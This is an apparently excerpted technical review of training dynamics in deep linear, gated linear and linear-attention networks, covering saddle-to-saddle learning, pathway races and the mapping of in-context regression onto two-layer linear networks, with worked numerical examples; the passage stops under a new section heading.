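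*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) had already found that adding layers strengthens the tendency towards low rank and often makes recovery of the hidden matrix more accurate. Li and colleagues explain why. If the product matrix starts at size α and the best solution has rank one, the unwanted second component in a two-layer network ends up at roughly α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest growth rates. This may not be small if μ₂ is close to μ₁. With three or more layers, the second component stays proportional to α. They proved this only for the case where the product starts as a multiple of the identity. Going well beyond three layers brought little further benefit.

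### What is proved about the sequence

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied when training starts near a saddle. They drew every weight at random with variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers, and let the width grow. When γ is below 1, the starting point is very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, but when γ is above 1, it is close to a saddle and far from every minimum. With γ = 2, for example, making the network a hundred times wider brings the starting point about ten times closer to a saddle.

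In simulations with four weight matrices, increasing the width eliminated the plateaus when γ was below 1 and lengthened them when γ was above 1. When γ was exactly 1, the plateaus remained, but their length hardly depended on the width. Small individual weights are therefore not enough to cause plateaus. A wide network adds up many small contributions, so it can already be close to a solution even when each weight is tiny.

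They then fixed the width, let the starting weights shrink to zero, and proved that training leaves the origin as if the network had only one unit in each hidden layer. It then approaches a second saddle, where the product of the weight matrices has rank one. The result holds for a wide class of convex losses and does not require balanced starting weights, but the loss gradient at the origin must have a unique largest singular value. The waiting time grows as ln(1/α) for two layers and as α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers, where α now scales the individual weights. These rates match the single-mode formulas.

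For two or three weight matrices, the result holds with probability one. For more, the proof guarantees only a probability of at least one half, because it does not rule out training getting stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. The paper conjectures that this never happens.

Jacot and colleagues conjectured that training goes on to visit saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum, and named two obstacles to a proof. First, training might approach the second saddle along a bad direction, as in the example with b = −a, even though random starting weights almost surely avoid the bad directions around the first saddle. Second, for L above 2, the second saddle has a different shape from the first, because the loss curves upwards in the directions that change what the network has already learned.

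Some of the analysis carries over to nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the first escape from a saddle in deep networks whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. Along the fastest escape route, the largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds all the others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4). This factor is at least two in layer 16, so these networks also tend toward low rank, but much more weakly than linear networks do.

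### Diagonal networks, where the whole path is known

The most complete mathematical results are for diagonal linear networks, which give each input coordinate its own pair of weights and compute the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ. Training these networks only involves activating coordinates, without having to find directions. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the entire path of gradient flow for regression as the starting weights go to zero. The path jumps from saddle to saddle, and each saddle is the best fit that uses only the active coordinates. It ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. A recursive algorithm gives the saddles and the times of the jumps. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, also credit Berthier with a proof that covers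 the whole trajectory, not only its first stage.

In their own analysis of networks with diagonal weights, while coordinate i is inactive, the logarithm of its weight rises at a rate gᵢ, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the product uᵢvᵢ. A coordinate whose weight starts at size α becomes active once this logarithm has risen by ln(1/α), and growth during earlier stages counts toward that total. The next coordinate to activate is the first to reach the total, which is not always the one with the steepest gradient at the current saddle.

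Suppose that coordinates A, B and C have gradients of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. When A switches on, B has covered 80 per cent of the distance to switching on, and C has covered 20 per cent. Suppose also that learning A changes the gradients of B and C to 0.1 and 0.3. B still switches on before C, because it needs another 2 units of training time, measured in multiples of ln(1/α), while C needs another 2.7. A purely greedy rule would have picked C because its gradient is now steeper.

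A coordinate can also switch off again. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with variance one, let x₃ be their sum plus independent noise of variance one, and let the target be x₁ + x₂. The correlation of each input with the target sets its early growth rate, which is 2 for x₃ and 1 for each of the others. So x₃ switches on first, and its coefficient settles at 2/3. The remaining error is still correlated with x₁ and x₂, so they switch on later. Together they give the target exactly, while x₃ would add noise, so the coefficient of x₃ has to return to zero as the other two reach 1. When inputs are correlated, the final solution may therefore not use an input that was learned at an early stage.

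### Directions before strengths

Small random weights line up with the modes of the data during the first plateau. Near the origin, the vectors a_α and b_α from the previous section satisfy da_α/dt = s_α·b_α and db_α/dt = s_α·a_α. Their sum grows as e^(s_α·t) and their difference shrinks as e^(−s_α·t), so they soon point the same way.

Different modes may overlap in the hidden layer, but this matters less over time for the strongest one. Its strength grows as e^(2s₁t), while its overlap with the second mode grows only as e^((s₁+s₂)t). The angle between the network's leading direction and the correct one therefore shrinks as e^(−(s₁−s₂)t). With singular values of 4 and 2 and starting weights of about 0.0001, the angle has shrunk about sevenfold by t = 1. The strong mode's weights are still about 0.005, so the loss has hardly changed, and the mode does not appear until about t = 2.3.

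In 2022 Atanasov and colleagues named this early phase silent alignment, because it does not show in the loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) gives an exact account for white inputs and a hidden layer narrower than the input. One weight matrix starts at zero, and the other starts with random perpendicular columns of squared length 2ρ. As ρ goes to zero, the directions align within a fixed time, while the strengths start to matter only after a time proportional to ln(1/ρ).

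Martin and colleagues also proved when each mode appears. If time is divided by ln(1/ρ), a mode of strength σ appears at 1/(2σ), as long as the hidden layer has room for it. Because ρ is the scale of the squared weights, this is the same wait as ln(1/a₀)/σ. For singular values of 4, 2 and 1, the rescaled times are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, the actual times are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, close to the half-learning times from the sigmoid solution at that starting strength. Between these times the network computes exactly the modes learned so far, and they checked that each of these states is a strict saddle. This confirms the full sequence for two layers starting from randomly oriented weights, though the equal column lengths and the zero matrix still make this initialization a special case.

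When the input, hidden and output dimensions all go to infinity in proportion, the data have so many modes that their singular values fill a continuous range, and the separate learning steps merge. At rescaled time t, the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2t) and none of the weaker ones. This threshold drops steadily until the hidden layer is full or no modes remain. After the first plateau, the loss falls smoothly, although the network still learns modes strictly in order of strength. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network learns everything at once.

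Alignment is also less precise in this limit. With a few well-separated modes, the error in the directions shrinks exponentially. When neighbouring singular values are almost equal, the network takes a long time to separate their directions. Martin and colleagues could prove only that the error in the leading group of directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

Much less is known about alignment in networks with more than two layers. In simulations with a single output, Atanasov and colleagues found that alignment still came before growth, but the two no longer happened on separate timescales. Martin and colleagues list a rigorous account of these deeper networks as an open problem.

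## How can linear theory describe computation that depends on context?

A deep linear network applies the same matrix to every input, so it cannot do many simple tasks. Suppose a network receives two numbers, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and must return the first in context 1 and the second in context 2. The best single matrix averages them. Given 0.8 and −0.4, it returns 0.2 in both contexts. Two linear networks, one for each context, could do the task perfectly if something switched between them. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) develops a theory of such switched networks and shows that most of the mathematics of deep linear networks still applies.

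### Gates and pathways

A gated deep linear network is a graph in which each node is a layer of units and each edge is a weight matrix. Every node and edge also has a gate, a number that multiplies whatever passes through it. A gate of 1 is open and a gate of 0 is closed. The activity of node v is

h_v = g_v · Σ g_e W_e h_source(e),

where the sum runs over the edges e that lead into v.

A pathway is a chain of edges from an input to an output. Its gate g_p is the product of the gates along it, so one closed gate closes the whole pathway. For any single example, the network multiplies the input by the matrices along each open pathway and adds the results, which is a linear operation. But different examples can open different pathways, so the network as a whole is nonlinear.

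Saxe and colleagues specify the gates in advance for every example and treat them as part of the training data. The gates then act as constants when we differentiate the loss, and gradient flow for a weight matrix W_e gives

τ dW_e/dt = Σ_p A_pᵀ (C_p − Σ_j W_j G_jp) B_pᵀ.

The outer sum runs over the pathways p that use W_e. A_p is the product of the matrices after W_e on pathway p, and B_p is the product of those before it. The inner sum runs over all pathways j that end at the same output as p, and W_j is the product of all the matrices along pathway j. If the network has only one pathway and it is always open, this is the equation for an ordinary deep linear network.

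The gates enter only through the correlations

C_p = average of g_p · y · xᵀ,  G_jp = average of g_j · g_p · x_j · x_pᵀ,

where x_j and x_p are the inputs at the start of the two pathways. Each pathway therefore trains like a deep linear network on its own dataset, made up of the examples for which it is open. Two pathways affect each other's errors only if they are open on some of the same examples. A network with N pathways has N matrices C_p and N² matrices G_jp, and Saxe and colleagues point out that no other statistics of the data affect training.

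In the two-context task, a single pathway that is always open has C = (1/6, 1/6) and an input variance of 1/3 in each direction, so it learns the weights (1/2, 1/2). If each context has its own pathway, the first has C₁ = (1/6, 0) and an input variance of 1/6 in each direction, because it is open only half the time. The first pathway then learns (1, 0) and the second learns (0, 1), which together solve the task.

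### Four pathways for XOR

XOR is the standard example of a task that no linear network can do. The inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and the target is 1 if the two entries differ and −1 if they match. The average of the target times the input is (0, 0), so the input-output correlation has no modes for a linear network to learn.

Saxe and colleagues solve the task with four pathways, each open on one example. For the pathway open on (1, −1), C_p is (1/4, −1/4). Its single mode has s = √2/4 ≈ 0.35 and input variance δ = 0.5. The pathway's strength u follows the sigmoid derived earlier for a single mode and ends at s/δ ≈ 0.71. Since the input has length 1.41, the output ends at 1, the correct value. The other three pathways have the same s and δ, and no two are open on the same example, so all four learn at the same time. The loss is ½ − √2·u + u², which gives one plateau and one drop.

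This formula also describes an ordinary nonlinear network well. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, multiplies its input by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so it works like a gate. For instance, a hidden unit with weights along (1, −1) is active on the example (1, −1) and inactive on the other three. Saxe and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, starting from very small weights. The hidden units formed four groups, and the loss curves from ten runs stayed close to the formula.

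The comparison shows that gated linear theory can describe how a ReLU network learns once we know the right gates. It doesn't show how to find them, because the researchers chose gates that suited the task.

### Shared weights and untrained routes

The routing task shows what happens when pathways share weights. The network has seven input domains and seven output domains, so there are 49 possible routes. In each example, the network must send an item from one input domain to one output domain, with the other domains gated off. The correct mapping from items to features is the same for every route. Each domain has its own weight matrix, and all routes share one matrix in the middle. Saxe and colleagues trained each input domain with only four of the output domains, which left 21 routes untrained.

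The shared matrix is in use on every example, while each input or output matrix is in use on only one example in seven. For a single mode, let a be its strength in the input and output matrices, and b its strength in the shared matrix. Then

τ da/dt = (1/7) · a·b · (s − a²b·δ),  τ db/dt = a² · (s − a²b·δ).

These equations conserve 7a² − b², much as the two-layer equations conserve a² − b². If both strengths start near zero, b therefore ends up about √7 ≈ 2.65 times as large as a. If the mode's final strength a²b is √7, for example, a ends at 1 and b at 2.65. The factor stays the same if each input domain trains with more outputs, because each domain's matrix is still used on one example in seven. The simulated singular values matched this prediction well, especially the larger ones. The predicted loss curve was exact for decoupled starting weights and a good approximation for small random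 ones.

After training, the network also handled the 21 untrained routes perfectly. An item produced the same activity in the first hidden layer whichever domain it came from, and every output matrix had learned to decode this shared code. Even if input 1 has never been paired with output 6, training on other routes has already adjusted input 1's weights to produce the code and output 6's weights to decode it, so the new pairing works as soon as the gates open that route.

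### The race between pathways

The task does not force the network to use a shared code. The network could give each route its own hidden units and still reach zero training error, but it would then learn nothing about untrained routes. Saxe and colleagues explain the preference for sharing by comparing how fast different arrangements learn.

Suppose there are M input and M output domains, all M² routes are trained, and P routes pass through each hidden matrix. Then P = 1 means a dedicated matrix for every route, and P = M² means one matrix shared by all of them. The equations become

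τ da/dt = (√P/M²) · a·b · (s − a²b·δ),  τ db/dt = (P/M²) · a² · (s − a²b·δ).

Both rates rise with P. With ten domains and equal small starting strengths, solving these equations shows that the fully shared arrangement leaves its plateau about 24 times sooner than a dedicated one. If one network contains both, the shared pathways remove most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown much. The dedicated pathways then grow little further, because little error is left to drive their growth. This is the "race" of the paper's title. The equations treat each arrangement on its own, so they don't strictly prove which one dominates when all of them learn in one network, but the simulations from random weights support the conclusion.

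The advantage of sharing depends on how many routes are trained. In simulations with ten domains, shared codes dominated reliably only when each input domain was trained with about 40 per cent of the outputs. With fewer outputs per domain, the error on untrained routes was large. Large starting weights also prevented generalization. The network still fitted the trained routes, but each input domain kept its own random code.

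Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with images. They made 100 versions of the MNIST digits by shuffling the pixels in different ways, and paired them with 100 versions of the labels to create 10,000 tasks. Once training included about 40 per cent of the pairs, the network performed nearly as well on untrained pairs as on trained ones. They found a similar result with 1,600 tasks made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after using a pretrained network to turn the photographs into features. In all these experiments, the researchers specified the correct route for each example, so the results show what a network learns when its routing is already correct.

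### Finding the gates of a ReLU network

Jarvis and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks in 2025. They look for a gated linear network that gives the same outputs as a given ReLU network throughout training, and call it a rectified linear network. One always exists, because we can record which hidden units are active on each example and use that record as the gates. But this could give as many pathways as there are hidden units, which would explain very little, so the method is useful only when a few gating patterns are enough to reproduce the ReLU network's outputs.

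They began with a version of XOR that has a third input, equal to Δ when the target is 1 and −Δ when it is −1. For any Δ above zero, a flat boundary separates the two classes. One candidate network has two pathways, open on the positive and negative examples respectively, and uses only the third input. Another has the four XOR pathways. The pathways in each network have the following singular values:

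| Δ | Two pathways | Four pathways | Faster network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | four |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | four |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | equal |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | two |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | two |

The crossover is at Δ = √(2/3). In simulations over a range of Δ, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever gated network learned faster. At Δ = 0.5, a ReLU network learns a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would be enough. In this setting, ReLU networks learn the faster solution even when it is more complicated, contrary to the common claim that gradient descent prefers simple solutions.

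Jarvis and colleagues' main task resembles the canary and salmon example, with a context added. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and must produce the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. They found no hidden units specific to a single context. The ReLU network matched a gated network with one pathway always open and three others each open in two of the three contexts.

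Overlapping pathways like these can still produce a property that is specific to one context, because their contributions can cancel. Here is one way to produce a property that should be 1 in context A and 0 elsewhere:

| Pathway open in | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| all contexts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | closed |
| A and C | 1/3 | closed | 1/3 |
| B and C | closed | −2/3 | −2/3 |
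| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of features rather than to one. It appears here because pathways race to learn, and a pathway that is open in two contexts learns faster than a pathway that is open in one, since it learns from more examples. With C contexts, Jarvis and colleagues found one common pathway and C others, each open in all but one context, so each hidden unit becomes less specific as the number of contexts grows. The loss curves agreed closely with the theory for three, four and five contexts.

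To find the gates automatically, they trained the ReLU network several times and, every hundred epochs, recorded which hidden units were active on which examples. They then clustered the units with k-means and used the average of each cluster as a gating pattern. The number of clusters has to be chosen by comparing the resulting gated networks with the ReLU network. In the three-context task, four clusters recovered the correct gates. For this task they also proved that no other gates reproduce the ReLU network's loss curve, though the last step of the proof compares the two remaining candidates by simulation.

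The match is looser with a second hidden layer. All the units in the first layer stayed active on every example, so that layer was effectively linear. The second layer again had pathways open in two of the three contexts. The drops came at different times across 100 runs because the weights took different amounts of time to line up with the modes of the data. In a typical run, the common pathway lined up around epoch 500 and the others only around epoch 12,000.

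### When the gates are trained too

In the single-layer version of the three-context task, the right gates were constant from the start of training. In general, a ReLU unit's gate can change during training because it depends on the unit's weights. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, describe a ReLU network without biases as a gated linear network whose assignment of gates to inputs is trainable, but their analysis keeps the gates fixed. They prove that if the layers start balanced, the singular values of a network with fixed on-off gates follow the same equation as those of an ungated network of the same depth. They also argue that depth can replace the balance condition, because multiplying many random layers makes the singular values very unequal, which lines up the leading modes. Their experiments support this, but they do not have a full proof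 for training.

Work on attention has the same restriction. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) treats a simplified multi-layer transformer as a deep linear network with one pathway for each way of choosing a head in every layer. Three layers of eight heads, for example, give 512 pathways. Softmax attention weights take the place of gates, and the value matrices are the linear weights. The theory predicts how a trained network combines its pathways, and the paper uses it to remove heads that contribute little. But the theory takes the key and query matrices as given and describes the network after training, so it can't explain how attention patterns form or why they might form in stages.

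Like transformers, recurrent networks process sequences, but they read one token at a time and carry a hidden state from step to step. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, found that linear recurrent networks without gates learn larger singular values first, as deep linear networks do, and also favour those that occur later in the sequence. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows that gates change the effective learning rate for information from different distances in the past. A gate therefore affects how fast the weights learn as well as what the network computes, as in the routing task.

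Some recent papers train the gates, mostly in small models. Mamba is a recurrent architecture whose gates depend on the current token through trained weights. Shandirasegaran (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, proved for a simplified one-layer version that the gating weights come to align with the features that matter for the task and not with the others. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) follows training from random weights and finds that each example comes to update the hidden state much as gradient descent would update an estimate of the hidden rule. In another small model, *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that all the gates stay between 1/4 and 3/4 during an initial phase of training. These gates start partly open, unlike those of Saxe and colleagues, which are fully open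 or closed from the beginning.

The closest extension of the gated linear theory itself is Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. Their network computes the sum of c_p·W_p·x over its pathways, and gradient descent trains both the gates c_p and the matrices W_p. For two tasks and two pathways, each pair of corresponding modes reduces to

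τ_w dw_p/dt = c_p · (error),  τ_c dc_p/dt = w_p · (error) − (gate penalty),

where w_p and the error are vectors with one entry per task, and the penalty keeps the gates positive and limits their total size. Apart from the penalty, this has the same form as the equations for the two weights a and b, so a gate barely moves while the weights behind it are small.

Sandbrink and colleagues trained the network on two tasks in alternating blocks, without telling it which task was current. In the first few blocks, both matrices moved towards the current task and lost their fit to the previous one. Small differences between the pathways then reinforced themselves. A matrix that fitted one task better made its gate respond faster to that task, and the more the gates differed, the less each matrix changed during the other task. Eventually each matrix specialized in one task, and the network could switch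 tasks by changing only its gates. This happened when the gates had the penalty and learned faster than the weights, but not in a comparison network whose gates had neither property.

However, at any moment these gates have the same values for every input, and they change only after the network has made errors on the new task. An attention layer has to compute new attention weights for every sequence before any error occurs, using key and query matrices that are also being trained. If we treat the attention weights as gates, the correlations C_p and G_jp change whenever the key and query matrices change, so we can no longer calculate them from the data before training starts. Linear attention avoids this problem because it has no softmax. Each score is a product of weights and tokens, so the weights can again be separated from the data. Zhang and colleagues used this to relate a linear attention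 layer exactly to a two-layer linear network.

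## When does a linear attention layer train like a two-layer linear network?

A linear attention layer trains exactly like a two-layer linear network if each head has one merged key-query matrix, the task is in-context linear regression, and certain weights start at zero. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2025 by rewriting the layer's prediction. We can use the new form to work out how long the loss plateau lasts, the shape of the drop, and how the trained layer does regression.

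### Rewriting the prediction

The input matrix X is laid out like the regression table in the first section, with the query x_q in the last column and a 0 in place of its output. The layer's prediction is the bottom-right entry of its output matrix, the same position as the 0 in X.

Only the bottom row of each value matrix and the first D columns of each merged key-query matrix affect this entry. Set these weights to zero except for the last entry of the value row, vᵢ, and the top D rows of the key-query columns, which form a D-by-D matrix Uᵢ. The prediction then simplifies in three steps:

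1. Every head uses the matrix XXᵀ/N. The first D entries of its bottom row are β = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ, the average over the context of output times input. The query adds nothing to β because its output entry is 0.
2. The head multiplies this row by vᵢ, Uᵢ and x_q, so it contributes vᵢβᵀUᵢx_q.
3. The number βᵀUᵢx_q is a weighted sum of all the products of one entry of β with one entry of x_q. The weights are the D² entries of Uᵢ. If vec lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector, this sum is the dot product of vec(Uᵢ) and vec(βx_qᵀ).

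Now let z = vec(βx_qᵀ), let W₁ have the rows vec(Uᵢ)ᵀ, and let w₂ be the list of the vᵢ. Adding up the heads gives

prediction = Σᵢ vᵢβᵀUᵢx_q = w₂ᵀW₁z.

This is a two-layer linear network with D² inputs, one hidden unit per head and one output. The two models compute the same function for every setting of the weights, so their gradients are equal and they train identically from the same initial weights with any optimizer. Zhang and colleagues trained both with D = 4, N = 31 and eight heads, and the loss curves matched.

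### Where the context went

The layer still responds to its context, because β is part of z. In the regression example from the first section, the hidden rule was (2, −1) and the query was (3, 1). The three examples give β = (1, 0), so βx_qᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). If the rule changes to (−1, 1) and the inputs stay the same, β becomes (−1/3, 1/3), and the rows become (−1, −1/3) and (1, 1/3). A single head with v = 1 and U equal to the identity adds the two diagonal entries, so it predicts 3 for the first sequence and −0.67 for the second. The weights are the same, but the features differ. (The correct answers are 5 and −2, and we return to these errors below.)

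Each entry of z multiplies three entries of X: an output, an input from the context and an entry of the query. The features are therefore cubic in the sequence. But they contain no trained weights, so we can calculate their statistics before training, as we could with the fixed gates of the previous section.

### One mode and one drop

The equivalent network has a single output, so its input-output correlation is a single row and has only one singular mode. For this task the row is vec(Λ²), where Λ is the token covariance, and its singular value is

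s = ‖Λ²‖ = √(λ₁⁴ + … + λ_D⁴).

When training starts from small weights, the loss has one plateau and then one drop, so the layer does not learn the D principal directions of the inputs one at a time. This is because the gradient vanishes only where the layer predicts zero for every sequence or where the loss is at its global minimum. Zhang and colleagues list the all-zero weights as the only point of the first kind, but the gradient also vanishes if all the vᵢ are zero and every vec(Uᵢ) is orthogonal to vec(Λ²). The layer still predicts zero there. If each layer of the equivalent network starts with norm w₀, escaping the plateau takes about (τ/s) ln(1/w₀), as for any two-layer linear network.

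For white inputs (Λ = I) we can solve the whole path. The entries of z are then uncorrelated, and each has variance δ = 1 + (1 + D)/N. The strength of the mode obeys the earlier equation du/dt = 2u(s − δu)/τ with s = √D. The prediction at time t is σ(t)·βᵀx_q, where σ = u/√D follows the sigmoid

σ(t) = σ_end / (1 + (√D·σ_end/w₀² − 1) e^(−2√D·t/τ)),  σ_end = 1/(1 + (1 + D)/N).

With D = 4 and N = 31, the final scale is 1/(1 + 5/31), or about 0.86. The escape estimate for a starting norm of 0.01 is (τ/2) ln 100 ≈ 2.3τ. The full solution reaches half its final height at 2.44τ and takes 1.1τ to climb from 10 to 90 per cent:

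| Time (in units of τ) | Scale σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 3.06 |
| 2.44 | 0.43 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The formula assumes that the key-query weights point along the mode from the beginning. With random initialization and D = 4, only about a quarter of their squared norm lies along the mode. The component that grows is therefore about half as large as the formula assumes, which delays the drop by roughly 0.3τ.

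When the inputs are not white, no exact solution is known for the whole training path. During the plateau, each Uᵢ grows in proportion to Λ², but the solution at the end of training is close to a multiple of Λ⁻¹. If the input variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first direction gets 16 times as much weight as the last during the plateau. By the end of training with N = 31, the last gets about 3.3 times as much as the first. The weights therefore change direction as they grow, as in Watanabe and colleagues' network with one exceptional input direction.

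Extra heads do not change what the layer can compute in this setting. Gradient flow conserves w₂w₂ᵀ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which is almost zero when the weights start small. Since w₂w₂ᵀ has rank one, W₁ must stay close to rank one. The key-query matrices of all heads are therefore nearly multiples of one another, and the layer has an effective width of one even with eight heads.

### How close the trained layer comes to least squares

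At the global minimum, the layer predicts

βᵀ (Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹ x_q,

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. Least squares would predict βᵀΛ̂⁻¹x_q, where Λ̂ is the average of xxᵀ over the examples in this particular sequence. In the example above, Λ̂⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). It turns β = (1, 0) into (2, −1), which is the hidden rule, and the prediction becomes 5. The attention layer cannot do this, because it has to use the same matrix for every sequence. In long contexts Λ̂ is close to Λ and the correction vanishes, so the two methods agree.

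The correction for finite N comes from sampling noise. With white inputs, β equals the hidden rule on average, but noise makes its mean squared length 16 per cent larger than the rule's when D = 4 and N = 31. Multiplying β by 0.86 reduces the expected squared error. The final loss is still 0.56, or 14 per cent of the initial loss, whereas least squares would make no error with 31 noiseless examples. At N = 310, the final loss is 1.6 per cent of the initial loss. The layer therefore approximates least squares well only when the context is much longer than the input dimension.

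If the context length N varies during training, the average of 1/N replaces 1/N in the formula. For example, when a layer is trained to predict every output in a sequence, its contexts range from 1 to 31 examples. The average of 1/N is then about 0.13, which lowers the final scale for white inputs with D = 4 from 0.86 to 0.61.

### The earlier convergence proof

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had already derived this end point in 2023, for a single head with merged key-query weights. They proved that gradient flow reaches the global minimum if the weights start small enough, with the two layers balanced and the same blocks at zero. Their proof uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, in which the squared gradient is at least a constant times the excess loss, so training cannot stop before the minimum. They noticed that the prediction has the form of a two-layer linear network and chose their starting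 weights accordingly, but did not work out the plateau or the time course. With the 2025 mapping, convergence for many heads follows from existing proofs for deep linear networks.

The 2023 paper shows that the trained layer's error on new data is at most of order 1/M + 1/N², where M is the number of examples in the test sequence and N the number in each training sequence. A longer test context cannot remove all the error. In the white case with D = 4 and N = 31, an unlimited test context would still leave an error of about 0.08, because the layer still multiplies by 0.86.

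The layer also fails when the input distribution changes. If we double every input in a test sequence, including the query, β becomes four times as large, and the prediction is four times too big when N and M are large. Least squares would adjust to the new scale. Training on sequences with different input variances does not solve the problem. When Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew each variance from an exponential distribution with mean one, the trained layer's average prediction was a third of the correct answer, even with unlimited context. In their experiments, transformers with the GPT-2 architecture handled such changes better, but still did not match least squares when the test variances were nine times larger than in training.

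### What the mapping needs

The mapping holds only for a single attention layer with merged key-query weights. A second layer's features would change during training, because its inputs would depend on the first layer's trained weights. Separate key and query matrices would add another trained factor to the product.

The zero blocks need more justification, because nothing in an ordinary attention layer holds them at zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that they stay at zero if they start there. The gradient of one block contains the average of the hidden rule w, and that of the other contains averages of products of three entries of w. These averages are all zero when the rules come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Because they are taken over all possible tasks, the argument holds only approximately for a finite training set.

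A linear attention layer does not train like a two-layer linear network at all if many training sequences share the same rule. The extra blocks then grow, and the layer can learn a fixed map from the query to the answer without using the examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the same rule to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training sequences. The larger this share was, the lower the training loss was just after the first drop.

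### Training on a limited number of tasks

The results so far assume an unlimited supply of new tasks. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, instead train a single head on P sequences, each with its own hidden rule. They fix the value matrix to the identity, so the merged key-query matrix is the only trained matrix. They also keep one of the blocks that the 2025 mapping sets to zero, which gives D(D + 1) trainable weights. If θ is the vector of these weights, gradient flow becomes

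dθ/dt = b − Aθ,

where b is the average of output times features over the training sequences. A is the average product of the features with themselves, plus a term for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This equation has an exact solution for any particular training set. Along each eigenvector of A, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. There is no plateau, as in any linear network with a single weight matrix, so the model cannot explain one. It does give the training and test errors at every moment.

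With D = 10, N = 100 and P = 10 training sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With P = 100, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. Larger input dimensions required more sequences to reach a similar test loss. The model has 110 weights, so 10 sequences leave most combinations of them undetermined. Without weight decay or the extra block, at least D² − P combinations have no effect on the training loss when P is below D².

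Bai and Huang call the first outcome memorization, but each rule appears in only one training sequence. The layer has fitted 10 particular answers, which doesn't show that it could recognize any of the 10 rules in a new context. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study a case where rules recur with fresh examples each time. They use the same cubic features and split the trained layer's prediction into a regression estimate and two kinds of noise. One kind is smaller for rules from the training pool than for new rules of the same type, so the layer does benefit from having trained on a rule. Their derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but its results agree closely with simulations.

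To fully memorize a finite list of training rules, a model would have to learn the best predictor for the training tasks, which averages the rules, weighting each by how well it fits the context. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that linear attention cannot express this predictor. They study kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, in this case polynomials of every degree. As the number of training sequences grows, the kernel model first comes close to in-context regression using terms up to degree three, then learns higher-degree terms that pull its predictions towards the rules on the list. A single linear attention layer has only cubic features, so it cannot learn the higher-degree terms.

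## Why do separate key and query matrices make attention learn in several stages?

Real attention layers keep the key and query matrices separate. A linear attention layer built this way can learn the regression task in several stages, whereas a layer that merges the two matrices learns it in one. Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that with separate matrices, each head multiplies three trained factors instead of two, and training can stall whenever the layer has learned some principal directions of the inputs but not the others.

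### Three factors in each head

In the simplest case, the key and query matrices have rank one (R = 1), so each token's key and query are single numbers. After we drop the blocks that start at zero and stay there, head i has a key vector kᵢ and a query vector qᵢ, each with D entries, and a value weight vᵢ. The layer predicts

Σᵢ vᵢ · (βᵀkᵢ) · (qᵢᵀx_q),

where β is again the average of output times input over the context. With at least D heads, the layer can compute everything that the merged version can, because any D-by-D matrix is a sum of D products of the form kqᵀ.

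Let A be the sum of vᵢkᵢqᵢᵀ over the heads, which is the matrix the layer currently places between β and x_q. Gradient flow gives

τ dvᵢ/dt = kᵢᵀ E qᵢ,  τ dkᵢ/dt = vᵢ E qᵢ,  τ dqᵢ/dt = vᵢ Eᵀ kᵢ,

with E = Λ² − SAΛ. Here S is the average of Λ̂², where Λ̂ is the input covariance within one sequence, and for long contexts S is close to Λ². The matrix E is the part of the task that the layer has not yet learned. It starts near Λ² and ends at zero.

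### A fixed point for every set of directions

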